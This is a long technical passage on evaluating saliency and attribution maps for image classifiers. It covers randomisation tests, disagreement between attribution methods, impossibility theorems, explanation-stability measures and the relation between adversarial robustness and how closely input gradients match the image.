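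Another repair, the smooth test, reduces noise before comparing maps. Like SmoothGrad, it averages the maps of N noisy copies of the image:

q = ρ( (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ , (1/N) Σᵢ êᵢ )

where eᵢ is a map from the trained network, êᵢ is the corresponding map from the scrambled one, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. Scores settled at around N = 50. Gradient-based methods lost some of their advantage, as Binder and colleagues' analysis predicts. The largest SSIM difference between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, however. Averaging also blurs the distinction between a plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

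The efficient test drops the comparison between maps and asks whether scrambling the whole network makes the map more complex:

q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e), with ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The program sorts the saliency scores into 100 bins, and pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. As a simpler example, suppose there are two bins, with 90% of the pixels in the original map scoring low and 10% scoring high. The complexity ξ is then about 0.33. If scrambling produces an even split, ξ rises to 0.69 and the result is about 1.1. A map of noise already has a high ξ, so scrambling can't raise it much.

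But this formula doesn't account for where the pixels are. If scrambling moved the bright area from the gazelle to the sky without changing the distribution of scores, the result would be zero even though the map had changed.

On the efficient test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original conclusion. No method ranked first in all four combinations of network and dataset. In some, random scores still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

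Hedström and colleagues also checked the tests themselves for consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their results can be averaged over the different groups of attribution methods:

| Images | Original test | Smooth test | Efficient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits and clothing | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The efficient test is more consistent on small, simple images, but almost no better on photographs. Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tried passes a yes-or-no test, because every map changed to some degree. This includes guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' test. Without an agreed minimum for how much a map must change, the same behaviour can count as a pass or a failure.

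### How researchers use the test now

Recent papers still run the test from the top down, and their results depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16 to test a method called SplitLRP. Rank correlation (about 1.00) and HOG similarity (about 0.99) between the old and new maps suggested almost no change, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found more similarity with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation. It interprets the low similarity as a sign that its maps highlight what the network sees, but the test can't show that much.

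*Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports rank correlation and HOG similarity for fully scrambled networks. Complete scrambling avoids the problem of intact lower layers. Noise still has an advantage, since unrelated noise also scores close to zero on both measures.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) makes a more useful addition, though it studies weather models, not image classifiers. It compares the trained model's map with the scrambled model's map, then compares each map with the input. The comparisons with the input can show whether the two maps resemble each other mainly because both resemble the input. The study repeated the scrambling with five sets of random weights, so the result did not depend on a single draw.

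The top-down test can also find a real fault unrelated to edges. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scrambled the classification head and found that maps built only from a network's activations barely changed. Such maps show where the backbone responds strongly, but they cannot show why the head chose "gazelle" over "antelope".

### What a pass establishes

A pass shows that the map depends on the trained weights, or on the labels if the researchers shuffled those. A saliency map needs this dependence to show anything about what a classifier has learned, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that it is not sufficient. A program could use the network's weights as the seed for a random number generator and draw a map of pure noise. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass both tests with excellent scores even though its maps contain no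 usable information about which pixels mattered.

The test evaluates the attribution method, not the classifier. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass, it still depends on grass even when the gradient method passes the test on it. Scoring classifiers by how much their maps change would not help either. Skip connections can keep a map stable and noisy gradients can make it unstable, so the score would partly measure the architecture.

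The parameter randomisation test also cannot detect a difference in robustness between two linear classifiers that have the same weights but different offsets. Their gradient maps are identical and stay identical when the weights of both are replaced with the same random values, so both classifiers get the same result.

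## Agreement across attribution methods, small input changes and models

Two attribution methods can both pass a randomisation test and still produce different saliency maps for the same prediction, so many people run several methods and trust what the maps have in common. The value of that agreement depends on how independent the methods' errors are. Suppose each of two methods has a 70% chance of correctly showing whether a classifier relied on the animal or the background. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time. Researchers apply similar reasoning to maps of slightly altered images and of different classifiers.

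### Measuring agreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) based the agreement measures in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* on interviews with 25 data scientists. All but one thought the sizes of scores could not be compared across methods. They looked instead at whether two methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same signs, where a positive sign means the feature supports the predicted class.

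For example, suppose two methods score three regions of a photograph:

| Region | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Head | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Grass | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Sky | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Krishna and colleagues define six measures. Four of them look only at the top k features, ranked by size regardless of sign. With k = 2, the results are:

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two that both methods include | 1 |
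| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include at the same rank | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both include with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the full rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.67 |

The same two maps agree completely on one measure and not at all on another, so a claim that methods agree is incomplete without the measure and the value of k.

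Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to explanations of ResNet-18's predictions on 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that masks parts of the input and fits a simple model to the results, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, and other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly. However, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each photograph, whereas the gradient-based methods scored tens of thousands of individual pixels. Two pixel-level maps can highlight the same animal but rank its pixels in unrelated orders.

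Disagreement is a practical problem. In the interviews, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. To explain their preferences, they often cited the method's theory or how recent it was (33%), or said that the explanation matched their intuition (32%), which is a judgement of plausibility.

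Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners (12 of only 14) either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb (seven people) or did not know how to resolve them (five). The other two proposed using a metric such as faithfulness.

### Why methods disagree

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they calculate different things. For a model whose output is 2a + b, the gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b, so a ranks first. For the input a = 1 and b = 4, gradient times input is 2 for a and 4 for b, so b ranks first. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature, and gradient times input measures how much each feature contributes compared with an input of zero.

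For this model, SmoothGrad gives the same result as the gradient, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same result as gradient times input. Krishna and colleagues found the same two groups in experiments on tabular data. Methods within each group agreed strongly, but the gradient disagreed strongly with both integrated gradients and gradient times input.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces such differences to five choices:

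- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which baseline to compare the input with
- which path to follow from the baseline to the input
- which altered inputs count as nearby
- what quantity a method passes back through the network's layers

Changing only how a method defines a feature's absence can change the result. To hide a gazelle's head, one method might replace it with grey pixels, while another might average over what could plausibly appear there given the rest of the photograph. The second method may put another head there, because the body makes one likely. According to the survey, the two definitions coincide only if the features are independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph are not.

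The choice of neighbourhood matters too. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats an explanation as a simple model g, often a linear one, that imitates the classifier f near one input. It defines the distance between f and a class G of simple models as the worst error of the best model in the class:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over x of error between f(x) and g(x))

The paper proves that if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of that input is at least d(f, G). Sampling along the line from that input to the one where the explanation is least accurate gives such a neighbourhood.

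Two attribution methods can both be accurate and still disagree if they use neighbourhoods of different sizes. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. A horizontal line at 1 explains it perfectly near x = 2, but is wrong by as much as 1 in a neighbourhood that extends back to 0. Even the best straight line for the whole range from 0 to 2 has a maximum error of 0.25.

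### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a feature's score shows how a model's output responds when that feature changes by up to δ. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

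The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously over a range wider than δ on either side of its current value, and the baseline has some weight in that range but more than δ away. A black image usually qualifies as a baseline.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

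Suppose a user wants to tell from the score whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the chance of correctly identifying a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly identifying a falling one, each for the hardest model of its kind. Under these conditions, any rule based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

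Two models with a single feature x show why. The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. The first model outputs x. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 for both models, although a small increase in x at the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The gradient distinguishes them, since at the input it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

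Bilodeau and colleagues' proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the input and any score, they construct a model that has that behaviour and receives that score from every complete and linear method. Integrated gradients and SHAP, given the same baseline, would therefore both give the feature the same score in two such models, and their agreement would not show which model's output rises.

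The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might be easier to interpret. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images, including CIFAR-10. They used each attribution method to predict whether increasing a pixel's value raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. Testing single pixels is harsh on saliency maps, because people usually look at whole regions and one pixel rarely has much effect. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing.

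Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose changing the input many times and recording the output. In one of their examples, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the user wants to know whether changing those pixels by 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

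*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations give a user no new information about a model if the user makes only weak assumptions about it, but can become informative if the user assumes the model is robust or simple. This makes it hard to infer robustness from a saliency map, because robustness may be one of the assumptions that make the map informative.

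### How agreement can mislead

Some methods agree because they perform almost the same calculation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that one form of layer-wise relevance propagation equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without offsets. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input, approaches integrated gradients when the steps between baseline and input are small. Running all four methods could therefore give a researcher little more evidence than running one.

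Such methods also share errors. With a black baseline, for example, neither integrated gradients nor gradient times input can highlight a black object. LIME and KernelSHAP maps will both misrepresent the effect of removing a segment if both methods hide it with the same grey fill and the classifier responds to the grey shape itself.

Developers can also train a model so that attribution methods agree more closely on it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. High agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the model was optimised for it.

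### Stability under small input changes

Explanation stability compares maps from one method before and after a small change to the image. Let e(x) be the map for image x, and let x′ be any image within a distance r of x. Two common measures are

local Lipschitz estimate = max over x′ of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

maximum sensitivity = max over x′ of ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

Lower values mean greater stability. Suppose a change of size 0.1 moves the map by 0.4, and a change of size 0.5 moves it by 1. If only these changes are considered, the Lipschitz estimate is 4, from the smaller change, and the maximum sensitivity is 1, from the larger one. As with adversarial attacks, a search may miss the worst change, which makes the map look more stable than it is.

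A map that never changes gets a perfect score on both measures, even if it is only a blob at the centre. The measures also depend on scale. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by ten doesn't change any predicted class, but it makes the gradient maps ten times as large and both scores ten times worse. Researchers therefore need to put maps on a common scale before comparing classifiers.

Even after rescaling, explanation stability doesn't measure adversarial robustness. A linear classifier's gradient map is the same for every image, so both scores are zero no matter how close the image is to the decision boundary.

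*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) gave an early demonstration that small changes to an image can produce a very different saliency map while leaving the predicted label the same. It also reports that the direction of change that alters the map fastest can be orthogonal to the one that alters the prediction score fastest. The paper cautions that these results do not show that the attribution methods are broken. If the classifier's gradient changes sharply between two similar images, a faithful gradient map must change too.

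Someone can also alter a model so that it produces different maps while its predictions stay almost the same.

### Combining stability with sensitivity

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, addressed the problem of maps that never change by adding a second requirement. A map should stay the same when the prediction stays the same, which they call consistency, and should change when the prediction changes, which they call sensitivity. They use SSIM, the measure of image similarity common in randomisation tests:

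consistency = average SSIM(original map, new map), where the prediction stays the same

sensitivity = average of 1 − SSIM(original map, new map), where the prediction changes

COSE = 2 · consistency · sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

The new map comes from an altered copy of the image. For sensitivity, it can also come from an earlier stage of the network's training. The alterations include blurring, colour changes, shifts, rotations and flips, all of which were also used in training the networks. If the program has flipped, shifted or rotated the image, it reverses that step on the new map before comparing the maps. COSE is the harmonic mean of the consistency and sensitivity scores, so a method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.3 gets 0.45. A method whose map never changes gets zero because its sensitivity is zero, and one that produces fresh random noise each time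 gets almost zero because its consistency is very low.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on five datasets with four network architectures. Grad-CAM had the highest average COSE, 64.7%, and came first in 65% of the settings. It did worse on a dataset of similar bird species, where its broad maps may not distinguish small details. With ResNet-50, it scored 44.0% on the birds, while integrated gradients scored 60.1%.

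The requirements are reasonable but not always correct. Daroya and colleagues show a flamingo that the classifier misclassified as an ibis after the image was altered, and treat the change in the attribution map as desirable. But a classifier could use the same parts of the bird in both cases and weigh them differently, so a faithful map might hardly change. A classifier could also keep its prediction after a shift or blur while relying on different evidence.

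COSE does not measure the robustness of predictions either. Consistency is an average over only the cases where the prediction stays the same after the change. A classifier that changes half its predictions can therefore score as well as one that changes none, if its maps are equally stable in the remaining cases.

Daroya and colleagues conclude that saliency methods explain vision transformers better than convolutional networks. This holds on average, but the best architecture depends on the saliency method. With Grad-CAM, the transformer ViT-B/16 had the highest COSE of the four architectures on all five datasets. With Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher-order derivatives to weight the feature maps, the convolutional network ConvNeXt scored highest on all five.

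### A reversal on chest X-rays

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that such dependence invalidates general claims about a classifier's explanation stability. Their position paper at the machine learning conference ICML compares three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. All three had an AUC above 99%. AUC is the chance that a random image from a class gets a higher score for that class than a random image from outside it.

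Elangovan and Ting measured stability under changes to the network rather than the image, by comparing maps from two stages of training. At the first stage, only the classification head had been trained on X-rays, and the backbone still had its ImageNet weights. By the second, the whole network had been trained on X-rays. They kept only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so changes in the maps could not come from corrected errors.

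They used Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, which weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient. After scaling each map from 0 to 1, they kept the region above 0.2 and calculated the IoU between the regions from the two stages:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Someone who saw the results for only one method could draw the wrong conclusion about the other, and a developer could choose whichever method made a particular network look more stable.

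The reversal is less general than the averages suggest. Within individual classes, the order reverses only for pneumonia. DenseNet201 leads with both methods on normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 leads with both on tuberculosis and lung opacity. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis accounts for over half of each average despite making up only 4.2% of the test images. In a further comparison, apparently without class weights, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM was only 0.019, an effect that Elangovan and Ting call negligible.

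The evidence that the scores depend on the attribution method is stronger. For COVID-19, switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ lowered InceptionV3's score from 0.720 to 0.404 but DenseNet201's only from 0.825 to 0.818.

How stable a model appears also depends on the measure. ResNet50V2 had the lowest IoU with both methods, but also the highest correlation between the maps from the two stages. IoU can be high because the maps are broad. Two unrelated regions that each cover 80% of an image have an IoU of about 0.67 on average.

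Elangovan and Ting disagree with the suggestion that one well-chosen method is enough. They argue that there are no agreed criteria for matching methods to networks, and that stability with one method does not guarantee stability with another. They also respond to the objection some might raise that unstable explanations don't matter if predictions remain accurate. They say that clinicians and regulators expect trustworthy explanations, and that highlighting different regions for the same disease undermines trust. This is a reason to care about the maps, but it does not show that a less stable map is less faithful, because training changed the networks between the two stages and a faithful map may have had to change too.

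They partly accept the third objection, that methods measure different things and so disagreement is informative. In their view, this is exactly why a result from one method cannot support a general claim. They add that a hospital still has to decide which result to act on, and recommend choosing networks whose scores vary little between methods. One of their proposals subtracts the variance between methods from the average score:

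score = α · average stability − β · variance between methods

With α and β both set to 1, Elangovan and Ting report 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3. But the class-weighted averages in the table are about 0.694 and 0.706, which puts InceptionV3 ahead. The choice of class weights can therefore reverse this ranking too.

The study covers only three networks and two related attribution methods. Its recommendation to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations is sensible, but two matching scores could still contain the same error.

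### Agreement between models

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) kept the attribution method the same and varied the model. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, covering topics such as credit and medical diagnosis, then compared the models' SHAP scores on cases where all five made the same prediction.

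In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. One reason is that trees can represent interactions between features, while a linear model cannot. In an experiment that added neural networks, scores often differed even between two networks, with an average correlation of 0.55.

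*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on them in different proportions, so no single ranking of the two can be faithful to all of those models.

Thackshanaramana proposes an Explanation Reliability Score, which averages the rank correlation ρ over every pair of k models:

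R(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ(i<j) ρ(φᵢ(x), φⱼ(x))

Here φᵢ(x) is the list of SHAP scores for model i on case x. With three models and pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, R is 0.6. Thackshanaramana considers explanations with R above 0.7 likely to be stable, and those with R below 0.5 unreliable.

Thackshanaramana tested the score by calculating R from four models and checking whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when R was above 0.7 and 34.1% when R was below 0.5. These figures may be too optimistic for new data because the thresholds came from the same datasets. The only result for images is a preliminary experiment on MNIST, in which 32.2% of comparisons fell below 0.5. This experiment measured how often explanations disagreed, not whether R predicts agreement on images.

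R would be hard to interpret for image classifiers even if it predicted agreement well. If one classifier recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass, faithful maps should disagree, and a low R would reflect a real difference between the classifiers. If both rely on the grass, R could be high even though they share a weakness.

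## Estimating adversarial robustness from how well gradients match the image

Some measures compare a saliency map with the image itself, rather than with other saliency maps as agreement and stability scores do. The idea comes from the observation that the input gradients of an adversarially trained network tend to resemble the image, while those of an ordinary network look like noise. If this resemblance grew steadily with robustness, a program could score it to estimate robustness without running an attack.

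### Readable gradients after adversarial training

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They plotted the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, with respect to every pixel. The plots for ordinary networks had no coherent pattern, but those for adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people would notice. They did not smooth the gradients, and for photographs they only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest to between 0 and 1.

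One proposed explanation is that people don't react to tiny pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them should be closer to human vision. This argument is incomplete, because two observers can ignore the same changes and still rely on different parts of the image, such as a cow and the grass beneath it.

Tsipras and colleagues also use artificial data to show how training can change a gradient. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others are each very weakly related to the label. A linear classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can push accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, so the first classifier's gradient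 is spread over all the weak features, while the second's has one large entry. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) offer a different explanation, that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the set of realistic images.

Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory", and the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims about the human alignment of robust networks rest mostly on visualisations. Later studies collected data from people. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students without revealing which network had produced each one. The students' average trust in the classification, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. People respond to the difference,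 but such ratings measure how plausible the maps look to them.

The broader claim about human perception has less support. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 of the most robust ImageNet classifiers with people on 1,008 images. Six correlations between robustness and agreement with human judgements ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. But with only 17 classifiers, all of them robust, the test could easily have missed a moderate relation.

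### Alignment in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, quantified the resemblance between the gradient and the image. They began with a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of Ψ(x) = ⟨x, z⟩. The image x is a list of pixel values, z is the list of weights, and ⟨x, z⟩ is their inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

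To change the decision, an attacker must add a change e whose inner product with z cancels ⟨x, z⟩. A change of a given length has the greatest effect when it points straight along z or straight against it, and the size of the effect is then ‖e‖ · ‖z‖. The shortest change that reaches the decision boundary therefore has length

distance = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖

Since z is also the gradient of Ψ, Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an image and its saliency map as

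α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

For this classifier, α equals the distance. Both are the length of the image, ‖x‖, multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient, so they are largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image.

Suppose x = (3, 4) is an image with two pixels. With z = (1, 0), the classifier uses only the first pixel, and both the distance and α are 3. With z = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the image, both are 5.

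Most classifiers also add a constant, called a bias, to the score. If we add a bias of −2 to the first classifier, its decision changes when the first pixel drops below 2, which is a distance of 1 from our image. The gradient is still (1, 0), so α remains 3. If we add a bias of −4 to the second classifier, the distance from our image to where its decision changes also falls to 1, but α remains 5.

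Changing how we store the image can remove the error. If we subtract (2, 0) from every image, ours becomes (1, 4), and the first classifier can give every image the same score as before without a bias. No decision changes, but α falls from 3 to 1 and matches the distance again. Software often makes similar shifts, such as subtracting the average colour before passing an image to a network. Alignment therefore depends on a choice that need not affect any prediction, as Etmann and colleagues acknowledge. No choice of coordinates works for every classifier, because two linear classifiers that differ only in their bias have the same α in any coordinates but usually different distances.

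Dark images are also a problem because a black pixel, with a value of zero, adds nothing to the inner product, but the gradient at that pixel still increases ‖∇Ψ(x)‖. If a classifier recognises a handwritten digit partly by a gap between two strokes, the gradient in the gap lowers α, even though the gap is legitimate evidence.

### From a linear classifier to a neural network

For a network with several classes, Etmann and colleagues calculate α from the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The exact distance to the decision boundary is usually too hard to compute, so they approximate it with a quantity called linearised robustness. If i is the predicted class,

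ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of (Ψᵢ(x) − Ψⱼ(x)) / ‖∇Ψᵢ(x) − ∇Ψⱼ(x)‖

The numerator is the predicted class's lead over class j, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. If "gazelle" leads "antelope" by 2 and "dog" by 3, and the denominators are 4 and 10, the estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so "dog" is the nearer class even though its logit is lower. This estimate is the length of DeepFool's first step, and it is exact if the network is linear up to the boundary.

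To relate linearised robustness to alignment, Etmann and colleagues split each logit of a ReLU network into two parts:

Ψᵢ(x) = ⟨x, ∇Ψᵢ(x)⟩ + βᵢ(x)

The first part is linear in the image as long as the same ReLUs stay active. The second, βᵢ(x), is the combined effect of all the network's biases. For example, ReLU(x − 1) has a gradient of 1 at x = 3, so its linear part is 3, its bias part is −1 and its output is 2. The bias part can differ between images, so a single shift of the coordinates cannot remove it.

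If a network has no biases, linearised robustness equals the alignment calculated from the gradient of the lead over the nearest class. For other networks, Etmann and colleagues prove an upper bound, which they call Theorem 2:

ρ̃(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ · ‖ḡ† − ḡ‖ + |β†| / ‖g†‖

Here g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit, g† is the gradient of that logit's lead over the nearest class's, and a bar marks a vector scaled to length 1. β† is the difference between the two classes' bias parts. The second term on the right corrects for the nearest class, which α leaves out, and the third corrects for the biases.

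The theorem gives an upper bound on robustness. A high α raises the bound, but the actual distance can be anywhere below it. For the two-pixel classifier with a bias of −2, the bound is 3 + 2 = 5, but the distance is 1. With a bias of +2, α and the bound are the same but the distance is 5, so α alone cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

The corrections often make the upper bound too high to show that a network is not robust. If g and g† are 60° apart, the second term alone equals ‖x‖, the largest value α can take. Calculating the corrections also requires the lead over the nearest class and the gradient of that lead, and these are enough to calculate linearised robustness directly.

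### Alignment across networks and across images

To test the relation in practice, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, which makes predictions harder to change. They varied the penalty's strength to produce 16 MNIST networks of differing robustness. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned an existing ResNet-50 at seven penalty strengths. The penalty shrinks gradients, but this alone cannot change α, because the formula for α divides by the gradient's length.

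The researchers created 1,000 adversarial examples per network with each of three attacks. The simplest attack searched along the direction of the loss gradient, and the two more elaborate ones consistently found smaller changes. Linearised robustness correlated closely with the distances found by the strongest attack on both datasets.

On ImageNet, the median α rose with the median robustness for every attack used to measure it. On MNIST it also rose at first, then levelled off. Individual MNIST images with a higher α also tended to be farther from the decision boundary. For individual ImageNet images, α and distance to the boundary had no visible correlation in any of the networks, so α could not be used to tell which photographs were easy to attack.

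Medians can rise together without such a correlation. In the ImageNet networks, the inner product of the image and the scaled gradient was negative about as often as it was positive. Suppose its values for five images are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The median α is 1, because α is the absolute value of the inner product. If every value is twice as large in another network, the median α is 2. It rises because the values are more spread out around zero, but about half the gradients still point away from the image, so they "match" the photographs only in a weak sense.

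Etmann and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to non-linearity. In the least robust ImageNet network, the median size of the linear part of the lead was about 40% of the median lead, and it rose to almost 100% as robustness increased. They conjecture that the penalty made the ImageNet networks more linear, so that alignment grew both because robustness grew and because the two became more closely connected. The MNIST networks started out almost linear, but at a median linearised robustness of about 2.4, the linear part suddenly fell below half of the lead. Alignment levelled off at roughly the same point.

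This fits the curves of medians well but does not fully explain the ImageNet results. If the connection tightened, we might expect the two quantities to show some correlation across individual images in the most robust networks, but none appeared. Two medians can be equal even if the quantities differ on every image. Each series also started from one architecture and varied one training setting, so anything else that changed with the penalty, such as accuracy, would also track robustness. The researchers say other ways of making networks robust still need testing.

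In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used a different comparison on the Swin Transformer, a newer type of network. They correlated each saliency map with the image's edges on a logarithmic scale. Edges depend on differences between neighbouring pixels, so subtracting an average colour does not affect them. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the correlation averaged −0.45 for an ordinary network, which had no robust accuracy when each colour value could change by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. It averaged 0.56 for an adversarially trained network with 56.2% robust accuracy.

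The measure separates the ordinary network from the robust one, but it does not rank robust networks by their robustness. A network trained with a penalty on its loss gradient had the same correlation as the robust one to four decimal places, but a different robust accuracy (51.6%). Another, trained to align its gradients with edges, had a higher correlation (0.61) but only 35.0% robust accuracy.

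### Why adversarial training makes gradients sparse

Besides following edges, the gradients of adversarially trained networks are often sparse, meaning that a few pixels have large values and most have values near zero. The explanation begins with how an attacker uses a gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, consider an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the loss as much as possible, the attacker changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. For small changes, the loss then rises by about

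ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ| = ε‖∇L‖₁

The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, ‖∇L‖₁, is called its ℓ1 norm. With a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. Training a network to keep its loss low under such attacks is therefore similar to adding this norm to the training objective.

Penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient favours sparse gradients. The gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an ℓ2 norm of 5, but their ℓ1 norms are 5 and 7. If the attacker's limit applies to the total length of the change instead of to each pixel, the penalty is on the ℓ2 norm, and both gradients receive the same penalty.

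Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) found in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* that adversarial training of a one-layer network pushes a feature's weight towards zero if the feature's association with the label is weaker than ε. This happens to the weak features in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to ReLU networks with two layers and two classes. They studied a training objective with three parts: the ordinary loss, a term for how far the output can move within ε of each training image, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They then let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while the two penalties shrank at suitable rates. The best networks approach classifiers that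 are as accurate as the data allow and, among those, minimise

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data + c · complexity(f)

Here f is the network's output, complexity is a measure related to the size of its weights, and c is the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient appears in the limit, even though the original objective has no term for sparse saliency maps.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. In a central square, a coin toss decides each point's label, so no decision boundary there is more accurate than another. Ordinary training produced a winding boundary. Adversarial training with a limit on the change to each coordinate produced a boundary with horizontal and vertical stretches, where the output depends on only one of the two coordinates. When the limit was on the total length of the change, the boundary ran roughly diagonally.

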